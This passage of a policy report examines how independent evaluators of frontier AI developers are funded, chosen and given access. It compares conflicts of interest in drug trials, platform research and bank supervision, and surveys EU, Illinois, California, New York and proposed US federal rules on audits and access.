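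These comparisons do not prove that funding changes results, because companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different sponsors. For example, the maker of drug A might pay for one trial of A against B, while the maker of B, or neither company, pays for another. A drug appeared about 50% more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial. Differences in trial design and enrolled patients explained little of this gap. Unpublished trials seem to explain an important part of it, since the gap shrank once sponsors had to register trials in advance.

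Control over publication may distort the evidence more than dishonest testing does. Evaluators could reduce this risk by announcing their questions and main tests before they see the model. Apollo has already announced the four claims it will assess, so readers will notice if one is missing from its reports. Developers could also publish a list of every evaluation they commission, including those that end without a report.

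### Meta's 2020 election studies

Evaluators can refuse payment and still work on a company's terms, as academics did when they studied Meta's platforms, Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. Meta approached two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who chose fifteen other academics. In one experiment, the researchers showed thousands of consenting users posts in chronological order instead of the usual personalised feed. After three months, they found no significant effect on political polarisation.

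Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the project as an independent rapporteur. He judged in *Science* in 2023 that the research was rigorous and the academics honest, but that the project was not a model for future work with companies. He called it "independence by permission". Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew what other data existed, so the academics could not always tell what they should have asked for.

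The academic authors state in their papers that neither they nor their universities took money from Meta, that the lead academics had the final say over the text and analysis, and that they registered their plans in advance. These are strong protections against a company changing a result it dislikes. They do much less to address Wagner's objection, which is about what the company chooses to make available.

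Bagchi and colleagues questioned the feed experiment's findings in *Science* in 2024, reporting that Meta had made 63 temporary changes to its systems around the election, some of which reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed. The randomized comparison was valid for the feed that Meta ran that autumn, but its results may not apply well to the feed at other times. A developer could similarly strengthen a model's safeguards during an evaluation and relax them later, so evaluators need a record of such changes regardless of who pays them.

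### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to resident bank inspectors, and the evidence on those inspectors is mixed. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) found that closer supervision makes banks safer. The Federal Reserve divides the United States into twelve districts and gives extra attention to the largest banks in each, so the study could compare banks that were among the largest in their district with very similar banks elsewhere that were not. The banks that received more supervision had less risky loans and less volatile results, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. However, the study measures the amount of supervision, so it can't show whether inspectors need to be based inside a bank.

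Inspectors who work inside a bank may also come to defer to it. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. The people he interviewed described staff who were reluctant to challenge the banks or speak up to their own managers. One said that within three weeks on the job they had seen "the capture set in". The interviews were too few to show how common the problem was, but the interviewees had seen the work directly.

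JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on complex trades in 2012, even though its main federal regulator had dozens of examiners on site. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important information out of its reports and that the regulator had not followed up on warning signs it did receive.

Bank examiners can compel answers and do not need the bank's invitation. METR and Apollo have no such powers, so they are probably at greater risk of deferring to the companies they evaluate. However, bank examiners work confidentially, while METR and Apollo have public reports and reputations that give them more reason to resist deferring.

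### Assignment by a third party

If a third party chose the evaluator, a developer could no longer pick a lenient one or refuse to invite a harsh one back. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reports that an open letter supporting the 2024 safe-harbour proposal similarly asked for independent review of researchers' applications for access. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for a company to play evaluators off against each other. Current practice is almost the opposite, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each of its four assessors.

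Random assignment would sacrifice more expertise than it did in Gujarat, where many firms could measure smoke. SecureBio knows biology and Goodfire knows how to study a model's internals, so choosing between them at random could send the wrong specialists. An assigning body could draw only from groups qualified for the job. With three qualified groups, a company would have a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite, but with only one, nobody would have a choice. Li's study of grant panels also suggests that some loss of expertise is tolerable, since excluding reviewers whose work was close to the applicants' would have lowered the quality of funded projects only slightly.

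The assigned evaluator would still need the developer to grant it access. Developers have a legitimate interest in checking people who will see their secrets, and OpenAI reviews Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A fair compromise would let a developer object to a named person on those grounds but require it to convince the assigning body. The experimental evidence for assignment, from Gujarat, is better than the evidence for any other proposal here, but the experiment tested assignment only as part of the package.

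### Repeat checks and rotation

Repeat checks make a lenient report riskier for the evaluator. A second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests, or read the same records and reach its own conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees company accountants in the United States, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Checks take up more of the developer's staff time and increase the number of people who might leak a secret. They work best for tests that another team can repeat exactly, and they require the same version of the model. The Gujarat evidence supports repeat checks as strongly as it supports assignment, and their separate effect is just as uncertain.

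Rotation replaces the evaluator after a fixed period, so no team can expect to keep the work by being agreeable. It also brings in people who are not used to the company's way of thinking. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) shows that judgements depend heavily on who makes them. It compared state and federal examiners, who alternate on a fixed schedule at many US banks, and found that federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings about twice as often. The study did not test whether examiners become more lenient as they grow familiar with a bank.

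Rotating evaluators discards what they have learned, which would be a serious loss at a frontier developer. METR changed its mind several times about what might slow Anthropic down as it learned more over eleven weeks. Evaluators who had to leave after three months might go just as they began to understand the company. Replacing one person at a time, or overlapping two organisations for a month, would preserve more of what they learned. With only a handful of qualified organisations, the field could also run out of replacements quickly.

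### Pooled fees and government money

Under a pooled system, developers pay into a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes contributions of about $10 million to $50 million from each leading company, or roughly 0.05% of its capital spending at the time. The fund would both select and pay the evaluators, which the proposal describes as crucial. If a developer still picked the evaluator and the fund only covered the bill, the evaluator would have almost as much reason to please the developer as if the developer paid it directly.

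The sums look affordable. Anthropic's planned investment in the work with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four to twenty times the suggested contribution, although that money is for building capacity as well as fees. The harder problem is that a voluntary fund depends on its largest contributors. If five companies each paid $30 million and one withdrew after a harsh report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. A legal duty to contribute would prevent this. So would government funding, though ministers could still cut the budget. Evaluators would also depend on one funder with its own preferences. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities, and a single fund without competitors would concentrate control even further.

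The evidence for pooling comes from Gujarat and, less directly, from the drug trials. Oostrom shows that a sponsor's interest matters, but the sponsors in her study also ran or shaped the trials and influenced their publication, so her result does not isolate the effect of paying the fee.

### Philanthropic funding

Philanthropy already lets METR and others refuse developers' fees without waiting for a law or a fund. Donors can also support an unpopular investigation that no company would pay for. However, donations don't give evaluators access to models, and donors can bring in the companies' interests. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

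A donor's stake in a developer influences an evaluator less than a fee from that developer would, because the donor may never learn about a particular report and the evaluator may have many other supporters. The stake becomes a serious concern if it is large and the donor supplies most of the evaluator's income. Suppose a foundation gives an evaluator $10 million a year and owns $1 billion of a developer's shares. If a bad report lowered the share price by 2%, the foundation would lose $20 million, twice its annual grant. An evaluator could limit the problem by capping how much of its income comes from any donor with such a stake, but much of the field's wealth comes from AI companies, so a strict cap might leave it short of money. I know of no study that compares the findings of evaluators funded by philanthropists with those of evaluators paid by developers.

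### Cooling-off periods and disclosure

A cooling-off period bars someone from moving directly between a company and a job judging it. Brundage and colleagues want such periods in both directions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts. AEF-1 checks for employment ties, but Bak-Coleman says the check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Pending offers seem the most dangerous of these, because an evaluator who hopes to join the company has an obvious reason to judge it favorably, whereas someone who left last year might be either too loyal or too resentful.

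Restrictions on moving between developers and evaluators would reduce the expertise available for evaluations, because developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. A two-year ban on judging a former employer would have excluded some of those people while their knowledge was fresh. A ban on joining a developer afterwards would make evaluation jobs less attractive, and evaluators already struggle to match developers' pay. In US banking, senior examiners must wait one year before working for a bank they supervised. The suspicion that such moves corrupt supervision is stronger than the evidence for it. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more people moved between regulators and banks when enforcement was strict. This fits better with banks hiring examiners for their knowledge than with banks rewarding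 them for leniency. A ban limited to the company under review, with immediate disclosure of any job offer, would address the clearest danger and still let evaluators hire from other developers.

Disclosing conflicts is easy and can start at once. Mother Jones, for instance, ends its criticism of OpenAI by disclosing that its parent company has sued OpenAI. But disclosure leaves the incentive in place, and it can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people guessing did not correct for it enough. A student guessing the value of coins is in a very different position from a board reading a safety report, and professional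 evaluators have reputations to protect. Even so, a reader who learns that Accenture does other business with Anthropic cannot tell how much to discount Accenture's findings.

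## Laws that require access

Rules about payment and conflicts of interest matter only after a developer has given an evaluator access. A law can require developers to give access, but most AI laws so far only require companies to publish documents. The table shows the main rules on access as of the start of December 2026.

| Rule | Who must give access | To whom | To what | From when | Maximum fine |
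|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | The European Commission and experts it appoints | The model, including source code | August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it, for their riskiest models | Evaluators the company selects | "Appropriate" access, information and time | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | None of its own |
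| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | An auditor the company hires | Materials the audit needs | January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Frontier developers above set levels of revenue and spending | Auditors and licensed verifiers the company hires | Records, staff and systems | Within a year of enactment for audits | $1 million a day |

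The largest EU fine for a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would be $1.5 billion. Refusing to comply with the FRONTIER Act for a year could cost it $365 million. Illinois could fine it $1 million (0.002% of its revenue) for a first missed audit.

### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if a company's documents are not enough to establish whether it is complying with the AI Act, or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires a request for access to state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, and detailed rules on access, the choice of experts and fines followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings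 Implementing Act*. A draft of those rules also let the Commission demand model weights and access to the computers that host the model, the law firm CMS reported.

The European Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, to study a model on its behalf. Panel members must be independent of every AI provider, and the Commission pays them for their tasks. An academic could therefore study a closed model without the developer's invitation or money, but only to answer the Commission's questions.

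The Commission's power to evaluate models may not cover those that a company does not release. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face incident, so the company could argue that the Commission has no right to evaluate it.

### The EU code and its exceptions

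Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice make a more regular commitment. They agree to have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test any model that could pose a risk to the EU as a whole before releasing it. The code leaves "appropriate" access open to interpretation, so Charnock and colleagues proposed their Access Levels.

A company may do without outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already been through the full process. It may also do without them if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

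The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a company can cause its own search for evaluators to fail. For example, good evaluators may decline if the company offers three days of access and insists on a veto over publication. The exception also depends on who counts as qualified, and the European Commission has had to ask experts to help work out the requirements.

After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access and publish the criteria for choosing among applicants. They also promise not to sue these evaluators or close their accounts for testing in good faith, and normally not to delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024. But each company decides whom to admit, so no individual researcher has a right to take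 part.

Signing is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these commitments. A company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act, but can try to show compliance by other means.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois became the first US state to require independent safety audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 1 January 2028, a large developer of such models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check that it complies with the law.

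Illinois law requires that the auditor have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the law. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The law doesn't expressly mention staff interviews or use of the models, though an auditor could argue that some of this is necessary. METR already has more access at Anthropic by agreement than Illinois law clearly guarantees.

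The company writes the framework it is audited against. The auditor examines whether the company did what it promised and how good its internal controls are, but does not have to judge whether the promises were strong enough. A company whose framework calls for two days of testing for biological risks would comply by testing for two days.

One requirement goes beyond the framework by prohibiting developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. METR found at Anthropic that a public risk report understated the acceleration of research. An Illinois auditor who found the same would have to consider whether the report was misleading under the law.

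The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but has to describe and justify each kind of redaction as far as it safely can. Even the state attorney general, who alone can sue, is entitled only to a redacted report, and the law creates no procedure for challenging a redaction. The law is also unclear about what happens when a company hires an auditor but withholds a document. A company can be fined for failing to have the required audit, but refusing access isn't listed as a separate violation.

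Employees who assess or manage safety incidents are protected from retaliation if they report serious dangers to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law does not list auditors or embedded evaluators among those recipients, so it is unclear whether it would protect an OpenAI engineer who took a concern to Apollo instead of the attorney general.

One small provision helps evaluators before 2028. Giving a model to a third party mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can share an unreleased model without publishing the report that a release requires.

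### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use much the same definitions as the Illinois law. Neither required independent audits as of July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the difference as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

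Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, and say how far they were involved in assessing each new model. It can comply by reporting that nobody outside the company was involved. The public can criticise a developer for this, but the law doesn't require the developer to give evaluators access. The law also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. If the state pays for it, academics could gain computing power, though not access to closed models.

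Two other California bills from 2025 were meant to build up the AI auditing profession. SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither appears to have become law by December 2026, and neither would have forced a developer to give an auditor access.

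### The FRONTIER Act

The strongest access rights are in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It has two tiers, based on a developer's finances over the previous three years.

The federal bill would require an annual audit, like the one in Illinois, for any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. The auditor would have a right to interview staff, examine systems and read documents. Because its revenue threshold is so low, the bill would cover some companies that Illinois leaves out, such as a start-up that had spent $2 billion and earned $100 million over three years.

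A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, including for models it uses only internally. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not hold back an unfavourable report. The verifier would have to include any significant limit on access in its report.

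The bill also deals with several weaknesses in current agreements:

- Federal officials could see the unredacted report and ask the department to review a redaction they consider too broad.
- The department could order a second assessment to check the first.
- A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.
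- A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, so it could look for a lenient one. The risk of losing the licence would discourage leniency, but only if the department is willing to revoke it.

The bill is unlikely to pass in its original form. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two committees. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including third-party audits, which could have blocked Illinois's audits before they began. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would leave more protective state laws in force,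 but the full text was not out by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, who is joining the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

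### Voluntary agreements with governments

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company that refused to give its auditor a document would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure, but not a fine under the accord.

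Government testing of new models is also voluntary. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the body now called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to major models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute also depends on companies' cooperation. When Anthropic withheld a new Claude model from the institute's pre-release testing in 2026, as eWeek reported, the institute had no power to require access. In mid-2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

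Voluntary testing can happen before a model is released, which is a large advantage over the laws now in force. Illinois's audits will be annual, so a model could be on sale for months before an auditor looks at how the company assessed it. The Commission's power mainly concerns models already on the market. A government that relied only on these laws would often learn about a problem later than one with a cooperative developer.

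### Academics and the Digital Services Act

Almost all of these rules serve regulators, auditors or evaluators chosen by the company. None gives academics the right to study a model. The closest comparable law is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 40 gives researchers two routes. The simpler one covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts, and is open to qualifying academics and non-profit researchers. The other gives vetted researchers data that the platform does not publish, such as records of how it recommends or removes content. Detailed rules for the second route came into force on 29 October 2025. An application goes through these steps:

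1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision, which in practice often means Ireland's.
2. The coordinator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses who funds the work, can protect the data and will publish the results free of charge. The project must concern risks to the EU or the platform's measures against them, and must need the data.
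3. If the application passes, the coordinator sends the platform a formal request that specifies the data and how the researcher will get access. The coordinator has 80 working days to decide whether to do this.
4. The platform has 15 days to object, on only two grounds: it doesn't have the data, or sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the request.
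5. The coordinator decides on the objection within another 15 days. The platform can ask for mediation if it still disagrees.

A platform that refuses access can face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The main difference from AI companies' access programmes is that a public official decides who gets access. A platform can't reject a researcher for having criticised it, and must give reasons when it objects.

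Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. Restricting researchers' access to data was one of three violations, alongside misleading verification badges and a poor public archive of advertisements. X had forbidden eligible researchers to collect public data automatically and had made applying for access unnecessarily difficult. It has challenged the decision in court. In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. These cases all concern the simpler route, access to public data, so they provide little evidence of how well the newer route works.

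The same procedure would be too slow for many studies of frontier models. Eighty working days is about 16 weeks, longer than the time between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. An AI version of Article 40 would need shorter deadlines, or vetting that researchers could complete before choosing a model to study.

A law requiring access to AI models would also have to distinguish between kinds of access. Usage statistics, retired models and a promise not to close accounts resemble what platforms already have to share and carry modest risks. A model without safeguards is much more dangerous than a set of old posts, so a regulator would have good reason to uphold more objections to sharing it. Article 40 can apply to an AI product if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, researchers would get data about the service's risks in the EU, not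 a general right to examine the model.

### Whether to require access now

The main argument for requiring access by law is that some companies won't cooperate voluntarily. When access is voluntary, the public learns most about developers that are willing to be examined, and these may not be the ones with the most to hide. If audits were legally required, a company could no longer respond to a harsh report by ending them, though auditors would still have an incentive to please a company that could replace them.

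Those who would wait to require audits point out that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier developer well. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues describe standards for this work as nascent and warn that audits could become a checkbox exercise. A weak audit could be worse than none if customers and ministers mistook it for proof of safety.

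King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, replies that the FRONTIER Act avoids fixing technical standards in law. Verifiers would propose their own methods, and the government would license those whose plans were good enough. This makes the rules easier to update, but leaves the hard part to the Department of Commerce, which would have 180 days to write regulations defining what counts as good enough.

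The objection is much weaker for compliance audits. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, and whether anyone overruled the result, is ordinary auditing that requires some technical knowledge. Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable is far harder, as METR's wide range of estimates at Anthropic showed. Legislators could reasonably require compliance audits now and phase in risk assessments later.

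The shortage of auditors also looks less serious for compliance audits. Suppose ten developers each needed an annual audit as large as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, which took six people four months. That would take 240 person-months a year, or 20 people working full-time. About 600 people worked in technical AI safety in 2025. Many of them work for developers or have never audited anything, and continuous assessment would need more people, but having 20 full-time auditors by 2028 is feasible. Requiring audits would also give firms a reason to train staff. One supporter, quoted by Capitol Releases, calls federal third-party evaluation "a very good way to build capacity".

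Under the FRONTIER Act, companies' duty to hire a verifier would begin up to a year after the government first licensed one with room for a client. The act would also let verifiers subcontract to specialists, and require a yearly report to Congress on whether the market had enough verifiers. The delay protects companies from having to hire a verifier when none is available, but an administration that disliked the law could keep the duty from taking effect by licensing nobody. A fixed date, as in Illinois, avoids that problem but risks poor early audits.

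Security is a good reason to control how auditors work, but a poor reason to refuse them entirely. Outsiders can be careless, as METR's stolen API key shows, and compulsory audits would give more people access to valuable secrets. To limit these risks, Illinois lets companies impose strict conditions, but these could also make it hard for an auditor to keep the evidence behind a finding. The FRONTIER Act would require conditions on verifiers to be reasonable and narrowly tailored. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a named liaison and standard terms could reduce the burden on a developer's staff.

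A legal minimum could also become the most that companies offer. Anthropic lets METR use its offices and internal systems, but after 2028 it could decide that letting auditors read documents is enough. Illinois's law doesn't prevent companies from doing more, and the accord and the embedded agreements could continue. Legislators could reduce the risk by asking auditors to report what they requested and did not receive, as the FRONTIER Act partly would, so that the public would know if a company cut back access.
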